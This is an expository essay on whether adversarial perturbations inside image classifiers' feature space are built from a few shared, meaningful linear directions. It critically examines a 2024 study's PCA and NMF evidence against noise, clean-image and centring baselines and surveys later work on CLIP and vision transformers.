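# Are adversarial perturbations in a network's feature space built from a few meaningful linear directions?

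## What does it mean to build a perturbation from a few directions?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The usual example involves an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "taxi" or "banana". Someone who can compute how each pixel affects those scores can change the predicted class by altering many pixels too slightly for people to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one of their comparisons, on handwritten digits, small adversarial perturbations caused more errors than much larger random noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable to people, but a classifier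 still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

A network processes an image in layers, so an adversarial change to the pixels shifts the numbers that each layer computes. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, argued that these shifts are sums of a few components that many images share. This claim combines several assertions, and some of them could be true while others are false.

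### Attacks and their limits

An attack is the procedure that finds the perturbation. An untargeted attack tries to make the network assign the image to any wrong class. A targeted attack tries to make the network assign it to one wrong class chosen in advance, called the target class. The image's own class is called the source class. We write x for the clean image and δ for the perturbation, so the attacked image is x + δ.

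To keep the two images alike, the attacker usually limits the size of δ to some ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common measures of size: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses limits of 16 or less, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, in most of its experiments because people see such a change as faint noise or not at all.

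Four attacks supply most of the evidence about shared directions:

- The basic iterative method, from Kurakin and colleagues, moves every pixel by a small fixed step in whichever direction favours the target class, recomputes the gradient and repeats, clipping any pixel that strays more than ε from its original value.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used as their main tool, takes the same kind of step and then projects the result back into the allowed set, typically from a random starting point.
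- The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed ε. It searches for the smallest δ that reaches the target class, by minimising the size of δ plus a penalty for falling short of the target.
- The adversarial patch, from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gives up on invisibility and covers a small region of the image with a conspicuous pattern, optimised over many images, positions and rotations.

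The basic iterative method and PGD differ mainly in PGD's random start, because projection and pixel-by-pixel clipping are the same operation under an L∞ limit. If the two attacks produce similar shifts inside a network, that is weak evidence about attacks in general. The patch is a special case for a different reason. When Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker next to a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. The same sticker is meant to work in any scene, so some uniformity in its internal effect is to be expected. None of these methods is new, but PGD at least is still widely used. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

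### The same attack inside the network

Cut the network in two at some layer L. Let f_L stand for everything from the pixels up to that layer, and let the rest of the network turn the layer's output into class scores, or logits. For an image x, f_L(x) is an activation vector, a list of numbers with one entry per channel or neuron. The space of all such vectors is the feature space of that layer. The latent perturbation is then

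f_L(x + δ) − f_L(x),

the activations of the attacked image minus those of the clean one. Add this difference to the clean activations, run the rest of the network, and the output is exactly the output for the attacked image.

The pixel pattern δ and the latent perturbation can have very different geometry. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the angles between the resulting pixel patterns were close to 90°. They took this, along with other observations, as a sign that a subspace view of adversarial examples misses much of the richness of attacks. But nearly perpendicular pixel patterns can still shift a deep layer's activations in the same direction, because many different inputs lead to similar activations there.

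Mikriukov and colleagues attacked convolutional networks, in which a layer's output is a grid with a value for each channel at every position. They treat each position as a separate vector, so an image that produces a 7 by 7 grid in a layer with 512 channels contributes 49 vectors of 512 numbers each. A direction in feature space is then a fixed mixture of channels that may appear anywhere in the image.

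### Why directions at all?

The expectation that directions in feature space matter comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current form to a 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues, according to which neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it as a sum:

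f_L(x) ≈ a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + … + a_M(x)v_M,

where v_j is the direction of feature j and a_j(x) is the strength of that feature in image x. Subtracting the clean sum from the attacked one gives

f_L(x + δ) − f_L(x) ≈ Σ_j [a_j(x + δ) − a_j(x)] v_j.

So wherever the hypothesis holds, every latent perturbation is a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how much the attack changed that feature. The hypothesis doesn't limit the number of terms in this sum. The number of features M can exceed the number of channels (superposition), and an attack could change thousands of features slightly, so only measurement can show whether the sum has few terms.

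The hypothesis is also less settled than its popularity suggests. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is hard to refute because one example is enough to satisfy it. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is definite only once it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats it as a family of hypotheses. Claims about perturbations need the same details. Finding that perturbations are built from a few directions in one late layer of one classifier, for attacks aimed at "taxi", would not show that the same is true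 in an earlier layer or another network.

### One input, many inputs

For a single latent perturbation the phrase "built from one direction" is empty. Any non-zero vector equals its own length times one unit vector, so a decomposition with a single component always exists and always fits perfectly. (The 49 grid vectors of a convolutional layer give a one-image decomposition a little more content, though only about that image.)

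The phrase acquires content when one fixed set of directions has to serve many inputs. Call the latent perturbation of the i-th image d_i. A global linear decomposition is a set of directions u₁, …, u_k with

d_i ≈ w_i1 u₁ + w_i2 u₂ + … + w_ik u_k for every i,

where the weights w may differ from image to image, the directions may not, and k is much smaller than the number of channels.

In a purely linear model, one direction is enough to build the best perturbation for every image. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs with weight vector w, the best perturbation under an L∞ limit of ε is ε·sign(w). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why tiny changes have large effects. The score moves by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score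 moves by 1 for 1,000 inputs and by 100 for 100,000 inputs. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and that perturbations carry over from one clean image to another because the direction of the change matters most. This is an early form of the global claim, made about pixels. In a deep network, however, the gradient differs from image to image, so experiments are needed to determine whether one small set of directions covers them all.

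Two standard methods look for such a set. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the vectors d_i as the rows of a matrix, subtracts the average row from each, and finds the unit vector along which the remaining rows vary most. It then finds the next such vector at right angles to the first, and continues until no variation remains. If λ_j is the variance along the j-th component, the first k components together explain a share of

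(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_c)

of the variance, with c the number of channels. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a matrix that has no negative entries by a product of two smaller matrices that have none either. Its components can only add up and never cancel, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The price in this setting is considerable. Latent perturbations contain negative numbers wherever the attack lowers an activation, and Mikriukov and colleagues set all of those to zero before applying NMF. Whatever an attack achieves by suppressing features of the source class is then missing from the components.

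### The claim and its four parts

Mikriukov and colleagues studied attacks on five image classifiers and concluded that a latent perturbation is built from "few meaningful directions in the feature space", and that the perturbations of a given attack have a global linear decomposition. They also reported that a shift along the most prominent components can replace the attack, and that the components depend mainly on the target class and little on the attack method or the source class.

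Their vocabulary needs some care. They use "concept" for any linear component that the decomposition returns, and they grant that such components are not always interpretable to people. "Meaningful" in their sentence may therefore promise less than an ordinary reader would take from it. Split up, the claim looks like this:

| Part | Assertion | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | A few directions hold most of the variance of the latent perturbations | Variance explained, set against a suitable baseline |
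| Shared | Different inputs and different attacks use the same directions | Angles between directions found separately |
| Sufficient | Moving the activations along these directions reproduces the attack | Class scores after the shift |
| Meaningful | The directions stand for something identifiable | A description that holds up on new images |

Lee and colleagues review one version of the linear representation hypothesis that already distinguishes three claims: that all examples of a concept share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

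### Four perturbations in three dimensions

A toy case shows how easily the parts come apart. Take a layer with three channels and four images, all attacked with the same target class, and let the latent perturbations be

(3, 1, 1), (3, −1, 1), (−3, 1, 1) and (−3, −1, 1).

Their average is (0, 0, 1). After PCA subtracts it, the rows are (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (−3, 1, 0) and (−3, −1, 0). The squared entries add up to 36 in the first channel, 4 in the second and 0 in the third. The variance is therefore concentrated in the direction (1, 0, 0), which holds 36/40, or 90%, of it. The perturbations of all four images have components of the same size in that direction.

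Suppose that the rest of the network computes the target class's lead over the source class as h₃ − 0.5, where h₃ is the activation of the third channel, and that h₃ is 0 for all four clean images. The lead starts at −0.5, so the network predicts the source class. Each perturbation adds 1 to h₃, which raises the lead to +0.5, so all four attacks succeed. The direction (1, 0, 0) accounts for 90% of the variance, but moving a clean image any distance along it alone leaves the lead at −0.5.

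Only the direction (0, 0, 1) produces the perturbation's entire effect, yet PCA assigns it no variance, because every image moves along it by the same amount and PCA by definition subtracts the average. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026), on attacks against groups of AI agents, describes the same step, subtracting the mean clean-to-attack shift before computing the principal direction. Without centring, the first channel's share in the toy case is 36/44, or 82%, and the third's is 9%, so the effective direction becomes visible but still looks minor.

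Two attacks can also each concentrate their variance in one direction without sharing that direction. Suppose a second attack on the same images produces (1, 3, 1), (1, −3, 1), (−1, 3, 1) and (−1, −3, 1). Its leading direction, (0, 1, 0), again accounts for 90% of the variance but is at right angles to the first attack's leading direction. Comparing only the top components would suggest that the attacks have nothing in common, although both succeed through the same average shift.

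Variance and importance can also differ in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one simple and one highly non-linear. It computed both correctly on new inputs, and its last layer read both out in the same way. Yet the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the non-linear one for around 5%. The top principal components therefore showed clear clusters for the simple feature and almost no sign of the other. These activations came from ordinary inputs, but PCA also ranks directions in latent perturbations by variance.

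A direction can be sufficient to flip the class even if it has no meaning we can name. In the example above, a shift along (0, 0, 1) flips the class whether the third channel responds to wheels, to a texture with no name, or to an arbitrary mixture of both. The direction (1, 0, 0) may have no name either. Finding a name for a direction afterwards is not strong evidence that it is meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues picked random directions in feature space, looked up the images with the highest values along each, and found that these images were about as alike as those that most excite a single neuron.

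The directions are sometimes easy to name. *StyleAT* (2026) applied PCA to the latent perturbations of BoundStyle, an attack on face recognition that alters visible attributes of a face. The top five components included ageing, lighting and head pose, but the second changed both the lighting and the shape of the nose. We would expect recognizable components here, because the attack works by altering such attributes. Naming the components is harder when an attack's pixel changes look like noise.

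### Why the answer matters

Researchers have proposed many causes for adversarial vulnerability, including predictive patterns in the data that people cannot see, high-frequency image content, and the dimension and curvature of feature space. Mikriukov and colleagues note that none of these explains every case. Stevinson and colleagues point out that existing explanations yield few quantitative predictions, and that the field cannot yet explain, in terms of internal representations, why particular perturbations succeed and why an attack built for one model often works on another.

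A global decomposition with all four properties would largely fill that gap. We could express an attack on a new image as a few weights on known directions, each with a description of what the attack had faked or suppressed. If the directions were concentrated, shared and sufficient but had no identifiable meaning, an attack would amount to a push towards the target class. A defender could still watch for that push, but nobody could yet say why the network responds to it. If the directions were only concentrated, the result would describe how activations vary under attack, but the cause of the misclassification could lie in a direction the analysis had discarded, as in the toy case.

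## How concentrated are the perturbations, and compared with what?

Mikriukov and colleagues measured concentration more directly than the other three parts of the claim. For each attack and each network, they counted how many principal components of the latent perturbations are needed to explain a given share of the variance. When the basic iterative method attacks ResNet18, a small image classifier, 59 of the 512 components explain half of the variance, but 298 are needed to explain 90%. Whether this sounds like "few directions" depends on which share we choose. To judge either count, we need to know how many components other vectors in the same layer would require, but the study doesn't make that comparison.

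### The experiment

Mikriukov and colleagues used five convolutional networks (VGG-11, SqueezeNet1.1, MobileNetV3-Large, ResNet18 and ResNet50) trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers picked 50 images from each of eight classes (taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana). They then tried to make each network classify every image as each of the seven other classes, using the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack separately. This produced 8 × 7 × 50 × 3 × 5 = 42,000 attacked images.

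The adversarial patches came ready-made from a public dataset, ImageNet-Patch, and do not depend on the network under attack. All 400 clean images received a patch of the same class, banana, including the 50 that already showed bananas.

Before running any PCA, they compared the activations of clean and attacked images layer by layer, using cosine similarity. A cosine of 1 means two activation vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In every network the similarity fell faster and faster with depth, which they call a snowball effect. For the basic iterative method and PGD, it was close to 0.2 in the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, disturbed the activations less. For the patch, similarity in the early layers was about the same as for the basic iterative method and PGD,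 but it fell less steeply and ended about level with Carlini–Wagner.

Embeddings in the early layers of a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into tiles and processes them as a sequence, also change little under attack. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that 80–100% of the embeddings in layers 0 to 2 kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to their clean versions.

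If the clean and attacked activation vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.2, the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.2) ≈ 1.26 times that length. So by the last layers, a change to the pixels that people can hardly see has become a shift longer than the clean activation vector itself.

Mikriukov and colleagues ran PCA on only one deep layer per network, because the attacks had the most effect in deep layers. They describe their choice of layer as subjective and qualitative. Their counts therefore apply to five late layers and don't show whether concentration grows or shrinks with depth.

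### From percentages to counts

The study gives its results as percentages of the number of channels, which equals the total number of components. The table below converts these percentages to approximate counts. The first number in each cell is how many components hold half of the variance, and the second is how many hold 90%.

| Network (channels) | Basic iterative method | Carlini–Wagner | Banana patch |
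|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (512) | 44 / 272 | 33 / 243 | 2 / 100 |
| SqueezeNet1.1 (512) | 46 / 272 | 48 / 276 | 5 / 132 |
| MobileNetV3-Large (960) | 36 / 342 | 22 / 254 | 7 / 172 |
| ResNet18 (512) | 59 / 298 | 53 / 270 | 6 / 164 |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 53 / 487 | 27 / 248 | 6 / 156 |

The table has no separate column for PGD because its percentages are always within 0.2 points of those for the basic iterative method. We would expect this, since the two attacks differ mainly in their starting point.

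Perturbations in wide layers look more concentrated when measured by the percentage of components than by the number. For the basic iterative method, capturing half of the variance takes 59 components in ResNet18 (11.5% of them) and 53 in ResNet50 (2.6%). Capturing 90% takes a smaller share of the components in ResNet50 than in ResNet18 (23.8% against 58.3%), but many more of them (487 against 298). The number matters to someone who wants to list the directions that make up an attack.

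The variance also falls off slowly, and there is no small group of directions after which the rest is negligible. In ResNet18, the average component accounts for 0.2% of the variance. The top 59 account for about 0.85% each, roughly four times the average, and the last 214 together account for 10%. Reaching 99% of the variance takes about 468 components, or 91.5% of them.

Patches are the exception. In ResNet50, six components (0.3%) account for half of the variance and 156 (7.6%) account for 90%, so each of the six holds on average about 170 times as much variance as the average component. But every image carried a patch of the same class, and a patch is a large, conspicuous object. If someone pasted a photograph of a banana into 400 pictures, we would also expect a few banana-related directions to dominate the difference in features. The patch results are therefore the weakest evidence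 in the table about imperceptible attacks, despite being the most concentrated.

The Carlini–Wagner results vary much more than those of the other attacks. In ResNet50, 12.1% of the components account for 90% of the variance, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for the basic iterative method. One possible reason is that PCA weights each vector by its squared length. If a few images in a batch needed much larger perturbations than the rest, those perturbations would account for most of the variance, and the components would mainly describe those few images. Mikriukov and colleagues do not report the perturbation lengths, which would show whether this is the cause.

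### How many components would pure noise need?

Even if the latent perturbations were pure noise, with every entry an independent random number with mean 0 and the same variance, PCA would find components of unequal size, because in any finite sample some directions vary more than others by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, gives the size of this effect. Mikriukov and colleagues give no noise baseline, so this calculation is not theirs.

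Take the simplest case, with as many vectors as dimensions. After scaling, the singular values s of such a matrix lie between 0 and 2 with density

(1/π)·√(4 − s²),

which has the shape of a quarter circle. The variance along each component is proportional to s². Now write s = 2 sin φ and keep only the components above some angle φ. They make up a share

1 − (2φ + sin 2φ)/π

of all components, and they hold a share

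1 − (4φ − sin 4φ)/(2π)

of the variance. At φ = π/4 the second expression equals exactly 1/2, and the first equals 1/2 − 1/π, about 18%. So in structureless noise 18% of the components already hold half of the variance. Solving for 90% gives φ ≈ 0.407 and a share of about 51% of the components.

With more vectors per dimension, chance matters less and the variance of the noise is spread more evenly across the components. With unlimited data, all components have equal variance, so it takes 50% of them to explain half the variance and 90% to explain 90%. The right baseline therefore depends on how many vectors Mikriukov and colleagues pooled in each PCA, which they do not state. They also do not state what their standard deviations were calculated across.

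Each PCA must have pooled vectors from at least ten images. PCA on n vectors can return at most n − 1 components with any variance, and reaching 99% of the variance took about 468 components. Each image contributes only 49 vectors at the ResNet18 layer they used, assuming the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels. The most natural reading is that they ran one PCA for each pair of source and target class, which would mean 50 images and 2,450 vectors per PCA. The table compares the same number of noise vectors with the measurements for the basic iterative method, at 50% and 90% of the variance.

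| Vectors and dimensions | Noise: share of components for half / 90% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 18% / 51% | – |
| 2,450 in 2,048 (ResNet50) | 20% / 55% | 2.6% / 23.8% |
| 2,450 in 960 (MobileNetV3-Large) | 27% / 70% | 3.7% / 35.6% |
| 2,450 in 512 (ResNet18) | 32% / 78% | 11.5% / 58.3% |
| Unlimited data | 50% / 90% | – |

On this reading, the perturbations are more concentrated than noise, by a factor of almost three at the half-way mark in ResNet18 and more than seven in ResNet50.

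The comparison is too generous, though, because neighbouring grid positions respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so the 49 vectors from one image are not independent. Suppose that each image supplied only about ten independent vectors, so that 50 images supplied 500. For ResNet18, the baseline would then be close to the case of equal numbers. The attack would still need fewer components than noise to reach half of the variance (11.5% against 18%), but more to reach 90% (58.3% against 51%). In ResNet50, 500 independent noise vectors would need about 7.5% of the components for half of the variance and 19% for 90%, while the attack needed 2.6% and 23.8%. So even under this harsh assumption about sample size, the attack is more concentrated than noise in its top components, but the concentration further down may not exist.

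It is also unrealistic to assume equal variance in every channel, because some channels of a trained network are active and others hardly respond. If the channels varied independently but their variances followed an exponential distribution, then with unlimited data 19% of the components would hold half of the variance and 59% would hold 90%. In ResNet18 under attack, about 59% of the components also hold 90% of the variance. A spectrum like that can arise even if no direction combines several channels.

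The usual way to get a baseline is to shuffle each channel's values separately among the vectors, which preserves each channel's variance but removes any coordination between channels. Running PCA on many shuffled copies then shows how concentrated the variance would be with the same sample size and channel variances. Statisticians call this parallel analysis, and anyone with the original activations could run it in minutes.

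Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, made a similar check on the pixels of adversarial perturbations that stop face-swapping software from recognising the person in a photograph. They treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a 512 by 512 matrix and compared its singular values before and after shuffling the pixels. About 31 components exceeded the largest value that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for pure noise. Across ten images, the top 31 components held 71% of the perturbation's energy (its total squared size) and the top 100 held 94%. Noise in a matrix of that size would need about 93 components to hold half its energy and 261 to hold 90%, so these perturbations have a lot of structure. They warn that the Marchenko–Pastur threshold is a reference line and not a significance test, because an adversarial perturbation isn't a weak signal buried in independent noise.

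Their method can be used to test the claim about feature space, but their result does not apply to it. A component in their analysis is a pattern of rows and columns within one picture, and any smooth pattern has fewer large components than the same pixels in random order.

### What would clean images give?

Showing that adversarial perturbations are more concentrated than random noise is weak evidence about attacks, because activity in a trained network is structured even without an attack. A claim about attacks needs a comparison with that ordinary activity in the same layer.

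The simplest candidate for a baseline is the spectrum of the clean activations. Suppose an attack made a fire truck produce the activations of an unrelated image from the same collection. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations, the difference between two independent draws has covariance 2Σ. The factor of 2 cancels when we compute shares of variance, so the latent perturbations would have exactly the spectrum of the clean activations. Any concentration they showed would be a property of the layer and not specific to attacks. This scenario isn't far-fetched for the last layers of ResNet50, where the cosine between clean and attacked activations can be as low as 0.2.

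In some networks, a single component can dominate the clean activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in DINOv2-base, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, one principal component holds 96.2% of the variance of the activations at image tiles. Adding registers, extra tokens that belong to no tile, reduces this share to about 4%. In the unmodified model, an attack that only changed the strength of that component would be enough for the 2024 analysis to find that one direction explains nearly all of the perturbations. The same attack might look quite different in the version with registers.

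A closer comparison would use differences between clean images of the source and target classes. We could subtract the activations of random fire trucks from those of random taxis and run PCA on the results. If attacks from "fire truck" to "taxi" were more concentrated than these differences, they would be using fewer directions than natural variation does. If they were equally or less concentrated, the small number of directions would reflect how the network separates fire trucks from taxis.

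Knowing which components hold the variance would be as useful as knowing how many do. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), a thesis, measures this in pixel space. It expresses each adversarial perturbation in the principal components of the clean training data, then adds up how much of the total perturbation falls on each component. The same method works for any layer. If latent perturbations fell mainly on the leading clean components, they would lie along directions in which ordinary images already differ. Perturbations along components in which clean images barely vary would be more unusual.

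The remaining control is random changes to the pixels. For a small change δ, the latent perturbation is approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the pixels. If δ is white noise with variance σ², then Jδ has covariance σ²JJᵀ, and the variance along each principal component is proportional to the square of a singular value of J. If J had one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, about half the variance (100/199) would lie in one direction, even though the noise was not chosen to fool the network. J differs from image to image, so pooling many images would reduce this concentration, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

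There is some evidence that a network's weights concentrate attacks in this way. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares an ordinary model with a compressible one, in which a few large singular values account for most of what a layer does. Attacks on the ordinary model aligned with all 20 singular directions examined, whereas attacks on the compressible model concentrated on a few strong ones. The compressible model's weights made some directions much more effective than others, so the attack algorithm didn't have to be designed to use few directions.

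Random noise shifts a network's activations less than an attack of the same size in the pixels. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that Gaussian noise with a budget of 4/255 per pixel value changed its features negligibly, while an attack with the same budget can change them completely. A fair control would therefore compare the shapes of the noise and attack spectra, or raise the noise until it moves the activations as far as the attack does. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes noisy images as a control in some exploratory plots of a vision transformer's features, but no one has yet used such a control to study how many components an attack uses.

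### The average shift drops out

All of these comparisons concern the variance that PCA measures. Mikriukov and colleagues centred their data before applying PCA, which removes any shift that all the vectors share. The three-channel toy case showed that centring can hide the one direction that changes the class. Some algebra shows how much centring can hide in a layer of realistic size.

Let μ be the average latent perturbation and S the covariance matrix. For n perturbations d₁, …, d_n,

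(1/n)·Σ d_i d_iᵀ = S + μμᵀ.

PCA without centring analyses S + μμᵀ, and ordinary PCA analyses S alone. The extra term μμᵀ acts along a single direction, so centring can remove at most one direction from each analysis, and the rest of the spectrum stays roughly in place. *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) derives exact results and bounds relating the components of the two versions.

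A single direction can matter a great deal, however. Suppose that an attack moves every activation vector by 10 units along a direction u and adds independent noise with a variance of 1 in each of 512 dimensions. The average squared length of a perturbation is then 100 + 512 = 612. The direction u accounts for 101 of this, or 16.5%, while every other direction accounts for 0.16%. After centring, u has a variance of 1 like all the others, so its share falls to 1/512, or 0.2%. A PCA table of this attack would therefore look like pure noise, even though the attack's one consistent effect is to move every image about 10 units along u, give or take 1.

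The amount that centring removed in the study also depends on how the attacks were pooled. If each PCA covered one source class and one target class, any push shared by all attacks towards "taxi" was part of the mean μ, so centring removed it from the table. If each PCA covered several target classes, the differences between their average pushes would have remained, as up to seven extra directions for eight targets. The study's later experiments, which compare directions across attacks and use them to replace an attack, rely mainly on NMF, which involves no centring. They may therefore concern partly different directions from those in the PCA table.

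Centring also affects patches and pixel-level attacks differently. A patch covers a small part of the image. If, as a simplification, it shifts 5 of the 49 grid positions by a vector v and leaves the others unchanged, the average shift is about 0.1v. Subtracting that average removes only about a tenth of the energy along v, because the difference between positions with and without the patch remains. An attack that shifted all 49 positions by v would lose all of that energy. This could explain part of the gap between 6 components for a patch and 53 for the basic iterative method in ResNet50. Repeating the analysis without centring would show how much.

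Other studies suggest that the average shift in real networks is worth keeping. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed this shift in CLIP from 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet pictures. They kept only the part that lies along the 256 directions in which clean activations have the least energy, then edited one layer so that movement along the resulting direction produces a large, readable response. They tested the edited network on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked pictures from another dataset. Responses were near zero for the clean pictures and mostly much larger for the attacked ones. So attacks on different images push CLIP's activations partly the same way, even across datasets. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the energy this common push holds, and their method favours directions in which clean images have little energy, so their results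 can't be used to estimate concentration.

The common part can also be by far the largest. *Semantic Router* (2025) describes a single perturbation that works on many images and is meant to produce a different chosen output for each of five image classes. It was tested on LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures. The paper splits the resulting shift in the features into a dominant part that all images share and a smaller deflection that depends on the class. A PCA of these shifts, centred over all five classes, would discard the dominant part and return only the deflections. Some common shift is expected when the same perturbation is added to every image, as with the banana patches. When attacks are computed separately for each image, as in most of the 2024 experiments, the size of the common part is still unknown, but it could be measured from the same data.

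### Later work and transformers

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this PCA, which pools latent perturbations over many images, on a transformer or other convolutional networks. Several studies have since reported that attacks are "low-rank" or follow a dominant direction, but they measure different things.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, make the broadest claim, and their models include a vision transformer. Their theoretical argument concerns pixels. For a classifier with C classes, the gradient of the loss is always a combination of C vectors, one for each class score. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values, so each gradient lies in a subspace with under 1% of the pixel space's dimensions. This is correct, but it applies to one image at one step. The subspace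 changes with the input, and the subspaces of many images can together fill a much larger space. PGD under an L∞ limit also replaces the gradient by its signs, which generally takes the step out of the subspace.

Liu and colleagues measured how the singular values change during attacks on 1,000 images. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on a dataset of birds. Their histograms cover several networks, two attacks and two datasets, but none shows random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how unusual these percentages are. As with the face photographs, the directions here are patterns of pixels within a picture.

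The closest evidence from inside a transformer includes a clean baseline. In *T-VSS*, Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026) took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a PGD-attacked version of each. They made 63 altered copies of every picture by cropping, flipping and similar operations, and passed everything through CLIP. For each picture, they subtracted the features of the uncropped version from those of its copies and counted how many directions hold 90% of the differences' energy. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, clean pictures needed 8.58 directions on average and attacked pictures 1.45. With ResNet-50 as CLIP's image encoder, clean pictures needed 8.28 and attacked pictures 3.37, though under a weaker attack.

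These are differences between versions of an attacked picture, and Jang and colleagues say that they are not an estimate of the adversarial shift. A likely explanation for the low count is that cropping partly undoes the attack. The copies would then all move back in a similar direction, so one direction would describe most of the movement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, observed the same contrast with a wider range of alterations, including compression and blurring. The features of clean pictures scattered around the original, while those of attacked pictures moved consistently in one direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this direction leads back towards the correct class.

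Jang and colleagues also measured the adversarial shift itself, subtracting the features of each clean copy from those of the matching attacked copy. The average shift over the 64 versions of a picture held 43.5% of the total energy in ViT-B/16 and 23.0% in ResNet-50. This share, ‖μ‖² divided by the average squared length, is what centring would remove. But each average is over copies of one picture that all carry the same attack, so these percentages would be the same even if the dominant direction differed from picture to picture.

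## Do different attacks share the same directions?

To see whether different attacks use the same directions, we have to find the directions separately for each attack and measure the angles between them. Mikriukov and colleagues did this with NMF and concluded that the directions depend on the target class, and hardly at all on the attack method or on what the picture shows. Some of this agreement between attacks comes from how they prepared the data, and some from the network's last layer.

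### The similarity maps

For each combination of source class, target class and attack method, Mikriukov and colleagues set the negative entries of the latent perturbations to zero and extracted three NMF components. They compared components only within the same network, because the channels of separately trained networks don't correspond. They plotted the cosine similarity of every pair as a heatmap, with similar components next to each other, so that a group of similar components appears as a bright square.

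Some of the maps compare attack methods for a fixed source and target class. Each of these maps has at least one group with components from different methods. For attacks that make ResNet18 classify zebras as bananas, one group has a component from each of the four methods, including the patch. But patch components are generally the least similar to the rest, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to the different nature of that attack.

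Another map covers attacks on ResNet50 that all aim at "taxi" but start from the seven other classes and use either the basic iterative method, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each combination of class and attack gives three components, for a total of 63. The map has two large bright squares of about 20 components each and several small ones of about three. The large groups contain components from vehicle, animal and fruit pictures. Mikriukov and colleagues report at least one large group for other targets and networks too, but they print only the taxi map.

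Mikriukov and colleagues do not interpret these group sizes, and the following reading is a guess. There are 21 combinations of source class and method, so we would get a group of about 20 if nearly every combination contributed one component. Two of the three components would then recur whatever the picture shows. A group of three could be a component that all three methods find for one source class.

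The three methods also provide less independent evidence than three distinct attacks would, because PGD and the basic iterative method are almost the same. The comparison with Carlini–Wagner is more informative.

A more serious gap is that each printed map includes only one target class, so the maps can't show that the directions are specific to the target. If the components from attacks aimed at "taxi" were as similar to those from attacks aimed at "zebra" as they are to each other, the shared directions would be a property of attacks in general, or of the layer. Ruling this out would require a map with several targets.

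### Evidence from the pixels

*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) also supports the link to the target class, although it looks at pixel patterns. It describes perturbations that each push a whole source class towards one target class. With no limit on their size, these perturbations resemble salient visual features of the target class. For a given target, the features become clearer the less the source class looks like it. Perturbations too small to notice may behave differently.

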